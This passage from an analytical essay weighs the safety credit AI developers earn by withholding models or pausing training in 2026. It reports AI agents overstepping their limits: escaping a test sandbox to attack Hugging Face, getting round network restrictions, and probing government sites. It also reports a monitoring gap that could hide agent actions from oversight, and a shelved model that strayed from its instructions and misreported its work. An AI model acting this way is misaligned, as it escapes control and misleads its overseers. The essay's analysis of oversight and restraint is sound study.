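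If GPT-5.5 was a perfect substitute, the capability stayed scarce for 23 days, whether OpenAI had always planned to launch on 30 April or moved the date forward from 10 May because Anthropic held back. In the second case, OpenAI's response would have shortened the period from 33 days to 23. Whether OpenAI moved the date matters more for predicting the next case, because a rival that speeds up in response to restraint is likely to do so again.

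### The credit in months

For the estimates below, I assume that Anthropic would otherwise have sold Mythos Preview to the public on 7 April with the safeguards it had then. I count the months before attackers could get an equivalent, then multiply by *q*, the probability that Anthropic would have made that release. I set *q* at 0.8, since Anthropic normally sells its best models but might have held this one back because of its cost.

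| What ended the scarcity | Date | Months of scarcity | Credit at *q* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, if it was a full substitute | 30 April | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fable 5, if attackers got around its safeguards | 9 June | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| An open-weight model, at the short end of the lag | Early August | 4 | 3.2 |
| An open-weight model, at the long end | Early November | 7 | 5.6 |

The credit therefore ranges from under three weeks to more than five months. The top row applies to an attacker who wants to break into a weakly defended network, because GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulation as often as the first version of Mythos Preview. The lower rows apply to someone who needs new exploits and can't get them from a public model.

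GPT-5.5 was probably a partial substitute. If it gave attackers half of what Mythos Preview would have given them, the credit is 0.8 months at full value plus half of the remaining time until an open-weight model arrived, with the total multiplied by 0.8. That comes to between 1.9 and 3.1 months. By comparison, the full GPT-2 stayed scarce for about six months before students published a good copy.

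### Repairs made in time

The months when the capability is scarce are worth more if defenders use them to repair flaws that attackers can't yet find. The benefit of those repairs continues after the capability becomes common.

In its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

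The record for open-source software is more complete. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself and publishes a dashboard of the results. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November. The November figures cover all the company's models, so not every fix can be attributed to Mythos Preview.

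| Open-source flaws, all levels of severity | 22 May | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Among the more serious flaws, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 by 22 May. Finding flaws had become much easier than checking and repairing them. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. A patch listed on the dashboard may also be missing from many computers, because users have to install it.

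Critics give a lower number. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported that VulnCheck had counted only 217 fixes. VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw that Anthropic knows maintainers have patched. The ledger may lag behind, but outsiders can't easily check the larger number. VulnCheck also found that duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Garrity had warned that other people would find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If they did, those repairs don't count as additional benefits of the programme.

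Some repairs didn't need the withheld model. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were mostly fixing their own code, which is faster than waiting for a volunteer, but their progress still weakens the claim that defenders needed special access to fix flaws.

Suppose attackers with the capability would cause 1 unit of harm a month for the 12 months from April 2026. A delay avoids all the harm until attackers get the capability, and repairs reduce the harm in each month after that. With a 4-month delay and repairs that cut later harm by 12 percent, the total harm avoided is 4 + 0.12 × 8, or about 5 units. The table leaves out *q*.

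| Delay | No useful repairs | Repairs cut later harm by 12% | Repairs cut later harm by 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 months | 0.8 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
| 4 months | 4.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 7 months | 7.0 | 7.6 | 9.5 |

Repairs add most to a short delay because more of the dangerous period is still ahead. But defenders can't do much in 23 days, so they would have to work far faster than open-source maintainers did to reach the top right figure.

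The 12 percent matches the share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched by November, but harm needn't fall by the same percentage. An attacker may need only one way in, so repairing 12 flaws out of 100 could leave the danger almost unchanged. But one repair in software that billions of devices use could prevent more harm than hundreds of minor repairs, which is why Anthropic prioritized serious flaws.

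As with the research on GPT-2, defenders could have started the same work after a public release, but attackers would have been searching for flaws at the same time. The limited release gets credit for only some of the repairs since April, those that defenders finished before attackers would have exploited the flaws.

### Marketing and control of access

Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* reports that Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, criticised what he called "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases. Garrity also wondered whether the project was a marketing campaign, since it launched with so little evidence. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the secrecy, writing in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that it was a problem for Anthropic to withhold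 the details and ask for trust.

Anthropic responds to the complaint about secrecy that publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Until a flaw is repaired, it publishes a hash of the finding, a code computed from the details, so that people can later check that the details haven't changed. The hashes don't show how serious the flaws are, so Anthropic relies for that on outside security firms, which confirmed 94 percent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. Results were worse for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, with a service Anthropic launched in October that leaves more of the checking to curl's maintainers. They rejected 19 of the service's 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and have yet to assess nine.

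I don't think marketing explains the whole decision. AISI tested the model independently and found a real advance, and Mozilla had hundreds of flaws to fix. The marketing charge is stronger against the idea that only Anthropic had something dangerous, because GPT-5.5 soon matched the model's first version on AISI's simulation. As with GPT-2, limiting the release would still count as restraint even if publicity was one of the motives.

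Another worry is how much power the arrangement gave Anthropic. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi Mowshowitz saw the limited release as necessary to avoid chaos, but noted that Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself. The company also chose who received the model first, and its launch partners included some of the world's largest technology companies. A small software company outside the programme had to wait for a partner to find its flaws or use a weaker model.

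Anthropic partly addressed this by adding organisations in more than 15 countries and opening applications to security professionals. It also changed its rules to let partners share findings outside the programme. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* describes this change as a way to avoid making the company a bottleneck. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, although not always alone. After export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5, it restored access for a set of American organisations only once the US government approved.

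## Training pauses and models kept inside the company, 2026

Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview left the risks of internal use in place, and an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 was an example of those risks. During a test of hacking skills, AI agents that no customer was using escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

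Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or postponed several kinds of work.

| What stopped | When | What continued |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks after the July incident | Some research jobs, under new controls |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
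| Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | 20 or 25 September to 1 October | Security tests using its strongest models |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Announced on 28 September, with no end date | Release of the earlier GPT-6 Astra |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November to January at the earliest | Work with existing models |

### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face incident

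In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI revealed its two-week pause in this training in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The pause was apparently already over by then. Right after the incident, the company had also stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code and then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one, but many were still waiting in mid-August.

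OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experiments, according to its September post on Astra. Neither that post nor the August one gives the date the hold began. If it began on 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack, it lasted 39 days. The posts differ on whether the run was already under way. The August post calls it "planned", while the September one describes restarting a run that OpenAI had paused. This matters because interrupting a run is better evidence of additionality than delaying a planned one.

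OpenAI said it slowed down because of the attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Some evidence of the slowdown predates the August post. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI staff had told a security conference that week that the company was slowing testing while it upgraded security.

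Part of the pause would probably have happened at any company. A developer whose agents have just broken into another business has legal and commercial reasons to stop similar work until it has fixed the problem. OpenAI has a stronger claim to credit for the longer hold on the largest run, which it used to collect more evidence that its models behaved as intended. The framework required strong safeguards for a Critical model, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it, so following it was still a choice.

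Rewarding a response to an incident also creates a bad incentive. Suppose one developer runs an insecure training environment that adds 5 units of expected harm. After a break-out, it pauses and repairs the environment, which removes 3 units. A second developer built a secure environment from the start. A credit register would show 3 units for the first developer and none for the second, although the first still poses more risk. The refrigerant factories had much the same incentive. In its report on the attack, OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

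### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a few clues. It got around the network restrictions through the system that translates web addresses, and reached a public chatbot. According to OpenAI's report, as cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitoring system detected the contact after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for about two and a half hours.

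That was slower than the procedure OpenAI had described in August, under which staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. The rule may not have applied here, because OpenAI found that its system had rated some of these incidents too low in severity. Staff had also treated some attempts as failures because the agent didn't get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached outside services.

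OpenAI then stopped other training and internal use of its most capable models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. According to the article, OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and expected to "hit pause" again.

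The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI described the pause as lasting 11 days, so OpenAI was counting from the incident on 20 September. Counting from the decision on 25 September gives six days. Someone who relied on the dates of OpenAI's two announcements would have counted 28 days.

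During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, and used them to escape their restricted environments, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. The delay therefore produced safety knowledge, as Gan's model requires. But the tests also meant running the company's strongest models with instructions to escape, so the risk from internal use did not fall to zero during the pause.

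Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed that it met its own condition for resuming training. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

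Like the first pause, this one was a response to an incident, and it came while lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down. OpenAI's decision not to return the model involved to training is the best evidence that it did more than it had to. It planned to replace the model with a new run, giving up computing work it had already paid for. That probably delayed the eventual model by longer than the pause did, although OpenAI has not said how much training it discarded.

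### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to The Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" OpenAI had set for staying within the scope of its instructions and telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. The new model was less lazy than earlier ones, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

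The planned launch suggests a fairly high value for *q*, the probability of release. However, an agent that goes beyond its instructions and gives a poor account of its work is also a bad product. Business customers might have complained or stayed with the previous version, so OpenAI could have had a commercial reason to wait. Without the test results and the required score, outsiders can't tell whether the model was unsafe, unreliable or both.

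It is unclear how long the restraint will last. Associated Press (2026) called the decision a delay, whereas CBS News called it a choice not to release the model. A two-month delay would earn much less credit than a permanent withdrawal.

The credit could shrink further if the company replaces the shelved model with other models of its own. Press reports said that OpenAI would use the same base model for further training and that it unveiled another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, within days. If so, customers may get most of the shelved model's abilities under other names. In an invented example, a withheld model would have added 2 units of harm a month for six months, or 12 in total. The company instead launches a smaller model that adds 0.5 units a month for three months, then replaces it with a retrained version of the withheld model, which adds 1.5 units a month for the remaining three.

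| | Units of harm over six months |
| --- | --- |
| Withheld model, if released | 12 |
| Smaller model, 3 × 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Retrained model, 3 × 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Harm avoided, 12 − 1.5 − 4.5 | 6 |

The company has avoided half the harm it might claim credit for avoiding. If it had planned to launch the smaller model anyway, that model would add the same harm in both cases, and the harm avoided would rise to 7.5 units. Applying this to OpenAI requires knowing whether GPT-6.1 Sol was already scheduled before 28 September and how it performed on the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

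Retraining can be the right thing for a safety team to do. If the new version reliably stays within its instructions, releasing a very similar model a few months later is a success, and OpenAI should get credit for the improvement as well as the delay. If OpenAI changed little besides the name, it should get credit only for the delay.

### Releases by Google in the same weeks

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after OpenAI shelved its model. Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a page on Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts news and commentary. Some of OpenAI's potential customers may have chosen one of these models instead.

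No public evidence links Google's launches to OpenAI's decision. Argon came out too soon after the decision for Google to have trained it in response, so it is an independent arrival, like GPT-5.5. Google could still have changed Argon's launch date in response.

### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

Anthropic disclosed on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks during the summer.

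Anthropic's larger decision was to delay its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He could extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by then, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

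Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay. If that is right, Anthropic has a stronger claim to additionality than OpenAI has for its pauses, because Anthropic wasn't repairing a breach. In February, Anthropic had also dropped its general promise to pause, and Amodei presented the delay as voluntary.

However, Amodei disclosed the original November date only after the delay had begun, so outsiders can't rule out other causes, such as late chips or a failed experiment. How Anthropic used its staff is better evidence. Mathur reports that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. This meant giving up other work they could have done, although some of the pretraining staff would have had less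 to do during the delay anyway.

Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. A company has to take such precautions before a theft, because it can't recall a stolen copy.

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because it is about half of a three-month lead. But starting training six weeks late may delay the finished model by less. For example, a pretraining run might take 12 weeks on the chips available in November. If the company has 50 percent more chips by January, the same run would take eight weeks, so starting six weeks late would delay the finish by only two. The credit should depend on when the model is ready, which nobody will know for some time.

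In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical about relying on such gestures. He agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its choices in ways that aren't obvious. An assessor estimating *q* would face the same difficulty.

### Risk from internal use

By November, staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep future models inside the company permanently. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills (2026, *AI employees sound alarm*) that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough to sell. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, and neither company has published test results that would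 let outsiders judge whether the models could be made safe enough.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, and OpenAI's later tests give a reason why an unreleased model can be even more dangerous per use than a released one. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the attack, but the agents in its own test did not have them.

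OpenAI notes that models in development may not have completed their safety and alignment training. Before the attack, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and internal job that used tools. It later built tests based on the attack and ran GPT-5.6 Sol in them without its product safeguards. The model tried to access forbidden targets 56 percent of the time. Astra made no such attempts, so better training can reduce some of this risk.

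Internal use is also extensive. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on coding agents, at customer prices. These agents work close to the company's code, research and training systems, which customers' agents usually cannot access.

Deciding not to sell a model could increase its internal use. Suppose releasing a model would cause 10 units of harm through customers and 3 through internal use. If the company instead withholds the model and gives its researchers the chips it would have used to serve customers, harm from internal use might rise to 5 units. Withholding would then avoid 8 units of harm rather than 10. The researchers might also use the extra capacity to build the next model sooner. This displacement would occur within one company, so it would not appear in sales figures.

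Some internal use is necessary to find problems. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an unreleased model trained to work on tasks for long periods. Limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that the company's evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and restored access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones it still missed to be minor, such as the model unsuccessfully trying, without a good reason, to access other employees' computing environments. A company that never ran the model would have avoided these failures but might have encountered them later in a stronger model.

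According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic waits 14 days before using a newly trained model that advances the frontier to work on future models, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company could claim a credit for such a wait even if it had already released the model, because the wait targets a different risk than withholding release does.

### A minimum score for isolated models

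In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a scoring system, based on banking rules, for internal models. Since the 2008 financial crisis, banks with riskier assets have had to hold more capital. Under Mehta's proposal, developers with riskier models would have to do more testing, allow more independent audits and accept tighter restrictions on what the models can access.

One of the scores, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

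ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model. A is its autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous system anyone has observed. R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect, where 1 matches the most widely deployed model.

Multiplying the three gives an isolated model a score close to zero, however capable it is, because its R is close to zero. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum R for models above a certain level of capability. The table uses invented values, with C at 100, A at 0.8 and a minimum reach of 0.05.

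| Use of the model | Reach | ECAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated, without a minimum | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Isolated, with the minimum | 0.05 | 4 |
| Widely used inside the company | 0.1 | 8 |
| Sold to the public | 0.6 | 48 |

If the company isolates the model instead of selling it, the score falls by 44 points with the minimum and by almost 48 without it. The difference is small in this example, but the minimum ensures that an isolated model still counts. Under Mehta's system, a government body would also recalculate the score whenever the model's reach changed. The minimum has to cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, in which reach changed without anyone at OpenAI deciding to change it.

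A model's score can also fall when nothing about it has changed, because reach is measured relative to the most widely deployed model. If that model doubles its reach, R halves for every other model above the minimum. An assessor using these scores to measure restraint would have to hold the scale fixed over the period, or the company could get credit for restraint just because a competitor's model grew in reach.

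Companies would also have an incentive to choose low values for A and R. Mehta would give assessors standard tables for both factors, require companies to publish a standardised score next to their own, and let outside auditors check them. The proposal also counts hours of adversarial testing, but gives less weight to hours from testers with limited access. For example, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers who can only send the model questions would count as 200. Mehta acknowledges that the system relies on estimates built on other estimates and could give false assurance. A and R are matters of judgement, so ECAR is better suited to ranking a company's models than to calculating a credit.

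### Contents of a checkable pause report

OpenAI explained its 2026 pauses in more detail than any earlier case of restraint, but its posts still leave out much of what an assessor would need. To check a pause, an outsider would need a report with at least:

- the training and release schedule from before the decision
- the time at which each type of work stopped and restarted
- the computing power used for training, internal research and customers before, during and after the pause
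- any exceptions, such as security tests
- the conditions for restarting, the evidence that the company met them, and who decided
- what happened to the affected model, including internal use, retraining and any later release based on it
- incidents that happened during the pause

The figures for computing power matter because a company can stop one training run and give its chips to another. Suppose a company normally uses 60 units of computing power for reinforcement learning, 20 for other training and 20 for customers. During a two-week pause, reinforcement learning falls to zero, but other training rises to 65. Total training falls by only 19 percent, from 80 units to 65, although the company can truthfully say that it paused all reinforcement learning. If it then trains at 88 units instead of 80, it makes up the lost computation in less than four weeks.

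A full report could reveal trade secrets or unfixed security flaws, so a company might show the details to an auditor and publish only the totals and dates. The auditor would need access to computing logs, because the company's own summary could omit the same runs as its public statement. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and these evaluators could check most of the list.

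The company should also say when a pause ends. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and told the public 22 days later. During those three weeks, lawmakers and competitors could reasonably have believed that its most capable models were still on hold. A notice on the day of the restart would have revealed no technical details.

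## Whether a rival's response cancels the credit

Competitors who believed in October 2026 that OpenAI's training was still on hold could have either used the time to catch up or slowed down too. Their choice would have changed how much risk the pause removed, but not necessarily how anyone should judge OpenAI for pausing.

If a company withholds a dangerous model out of real concern and a careless rival rushes out a more dangerous one to win its customers, total risk rises, but most people would blame the rival. If another company drops a dangerous model because it costs too much to run and nobody replaces it, total risk falls, but the company has done nothing to deserve praise. The formula for a safety credit deals only with risk, so praise and blame have to be argued separately.

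### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a simple model of how rivals respond to each other. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

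A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, but its lead determines how careful it can be. In a hypothetical case, teams A, B and C have capabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.8. If A chooses a safety level of 0.5, B can win only by cutting its own to just under 0.1, which makes winning worth about 0.1 to B. Letting A win is also worth 0.1 to B, because A succeeds half the time and B values that success at 0.2. B therefore has no reason to lower its safety level to beat A. In general, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is its lead over the next team divided by the enmity (here 0.4 / 0.8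 = 0.5), up to a maximum of 1.

Extra caution by A would increase the risk of disaster. If A raises its safety level to 0.7, its score falls to 0.3, and B can win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning this way is worth more to B than the 0.14 it gets from letting A win. The chance of disaster then rises from 50 to about 70 percent, or higher if C undercuts B. If A had still won, its caution would have cut the risk by 20 points, to 30 percent. B's response adds 40 points to that, which is a displacement rate of 200 percent.

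If a team drops out altogether, the effect depends on the gap between those that remain.

| Chance of disaster | Capabilities 1, 0.6 and 0.5 | Capabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three compete | 50% | 87.5% |
| The leader drops out | 87.5% | 25% |
| The second team drops out | 37.5% | 12.5% |

The leader's exit raises the risk in the first race, because it leaves two closely matched teams and the new leader has to cut its safety level to stay ahead. It lowers the risk in the second race, because it ends a close contest. The second team's exit can't raise the risk, because it can only increase the leader's advantage.

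Two other results bear on agreements between developers. Lower enmity reduces the risk of disaster. If enmity fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in the first race, the leader could choose complete safety. The risk rises when teams know more about capabilities. With three teams, an enmity of 0.8 and a µ of 1, the average chance of disaster is 58 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 69 percent if every team knows all three capabilities. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make trust harder. Inspectors could partly avoid this problem by reporting whether a company has kept its promises without revealing how advanced its models are.

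The model covers a single race for a single prize. It leaves out that real developers release many AI systems and can influence each other by example. The percentages are useful for comparing situations but are not estimates of actual risk.

### Other models and an experiment

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) extends this work to competition between states. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) explains that the 2022 paper combines a nuclear arms race, in which each side weighs power against the risk of catastrophe, with a patent race, in which nobody knows who will finish first and the winner gains an advantage. A rival might therefore respond to another country's restraint by slowing down because it sees less of a threat, or by speeding up because it sees a chance to win.

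*Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) complicates the case of pauses that produce safety research, because better safety methods may not reduce risk much if developers use them to justify more powerful systems. If a new method halves the risk of a given model, but developers respond by building models that would be 1.6 times as risky without it, total risk falls by only 20 percent.

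The leader could also offer something in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022) considers a bargain like the one for civil nuclear power, in which the leader shares knowledge with countries that agree not to race. A developer that simply stops has less to offer in such a bargain.

Direct evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development gave faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to the player's risk, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players tended to react to their rival's last choice, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often.

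These results give some support to both sides. A leader who plays safely may encourage a rival to do the same, but a rival who is behind is already more inclined to take risks. The players in the experiment bore the risk themselves. Developers also bear their own risk in the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions. Most of the harm from a dangerous AI system would probably fall on people outside the company that built it, so real companies may have less reason to be careful than these players did.

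### Careful leaders and careless followers

The usual argument against one developer holding back alone is that careful developers would hand the lead to careless ones. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise of a unilateral pause. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. But few of those programmes could pay for a leading model today, so the number of careless projects matters less than how many are close behind the leader. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the equivalent argument about countries, that slowing down for safety checks leaves a nation vulnerable.

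In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) show that this reasoning treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. They reply that racing increases the danger to the racer too and makes opponents more likely to race.

Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each side, racing alone 5, racing together 2, and holding back alone 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the danger of an accident lowers the value of racing alone to 3, each side does better by holding back when the other holds back and by racing when the other races. A credible decision to slow down can then persuade a rival to do the same, which it can't do in the prisoner's dilemma unless the rival expects to be punished later or the payoffs change.

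Companies can also copy each other's safety practices for commercial reasons. In his November essay, Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He argues that by spreading its practices, Anthropic could make the total risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist. This is a much larger claim than taking credit for a single decision, and its baseline is harder to construct. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

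Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practices, and considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits mention a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about the practice's importance.

Rivals have responded to individual acts of restraint in different ways. Students copied GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld it, while other developers adopted staged releases. Rumours about Claude helped to bring ChatGPT forward. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September 2026. OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's offer to let in outside evaluators. But when Anthropic announced on 30 November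 that it had delayed training its next model, OpenAI published an essay the same day without announcing a matching delay. By early December, no competitor appears to have postponed a training run in response. So far, rivals have been quicker to copy practices that require little sacrifice than to accept delays.

### "Someone else will do it"

A developer criticized for a dangerous release may say that a rival would have released an equivalent model anyway. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and points out that another scientist would otherwise take it.

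Glover accepts that if the outcome really would be the same, it gives the scientist no reason to refuse. But people often reach this conclusion by leaving out side effects, such as the example they set for others, or by treating a small effect as no effect. In another of Glover's cases, 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 bowls of 100 beans. No victim would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits have taken everyone's lunch. Glover therefore counts each bandit's share of the harm, however small, instead of rounding it down to zero.

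A developer's excuse that a rival would have released an equivalent model anyway can hide a large effect in the same way. Suppose a model would cause 1,000 units of harm over a year, and there is a 90 percent chance that a rival would have released an equivalent on the same day. Releasing the model still adds 100 units of expected harm. If the rival's release would have come three months later instead, the developer's release adds 250 units if there is such a rival and 1,000 if there isn't, or 325 on average.

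The excuse is stronger when the harm is certain to happen either way. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines two people who shoot a victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would kill. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died without their shot. Parfit argues that an act that makes no difference can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. He defines the group responsible as the smallest group that could have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently.

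In the earlier example about Meta's framework, two companies' models each gave terrorists the same missing skill. Both companies belong to this group, but a third company whose model couldn't have helped does not. By Parfit's reasoning, neither of the two companies can use the excuse, but the blame doesn't extend to the whole industry.

It fits less well if the rival was only about to release its model, because then only one company has acted. But a gunman who kills someone is still the killer even if a second gunman was waiting around the corner. A rival's intentions may reduce the difference a release makes, but they don't change which company supplied the attacker.

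Parfit does allow for harm that nobody can now prevent. In one of his cases, a victim has swallowed a fatal poison, and a second person can save someone else only by an act that also kills the victim painlessly a few minutes sooner. Parfit thinks the second person should act. A parallel in AI would be a case where a rival has already published the weights of a dangerous model. Another company might then be justified in releasing a similar model with good safeguards because it would help defenders who needed it, but the company would still have to show that its release didn't widen access for attackers.

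A company that withholds its model while a rival releases an identical one may have achieved nothing, in which case its safety credit is zero. It has still not taken part in the harm. Glover associates the refusal to take part, whatever others do, with the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a person can refuse to let lies enter the world through them, even if lies come to rule it. Glover was wary of this principle because it can put a person's clean record ahead of the people who would suffer. The conflict is sharpest when the displacement rate is above 100 percent, because withholding the model then keeps the company's record clean but increases the total harm.

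### Using one reduction to justify another risk

If restraint does reduce risk, a company might want to use the credit to justify a riskier decision elsewhere. Suppose one action imposes a risk that would be excessive on its own, and a second reduces risk by the same amount. In "Offsetting and Risk Imposition" (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity ask whether doing both can be permissible overall. The answer seems to vary by case, and it affects whether people can justify their emissions by buying carbon offsets.

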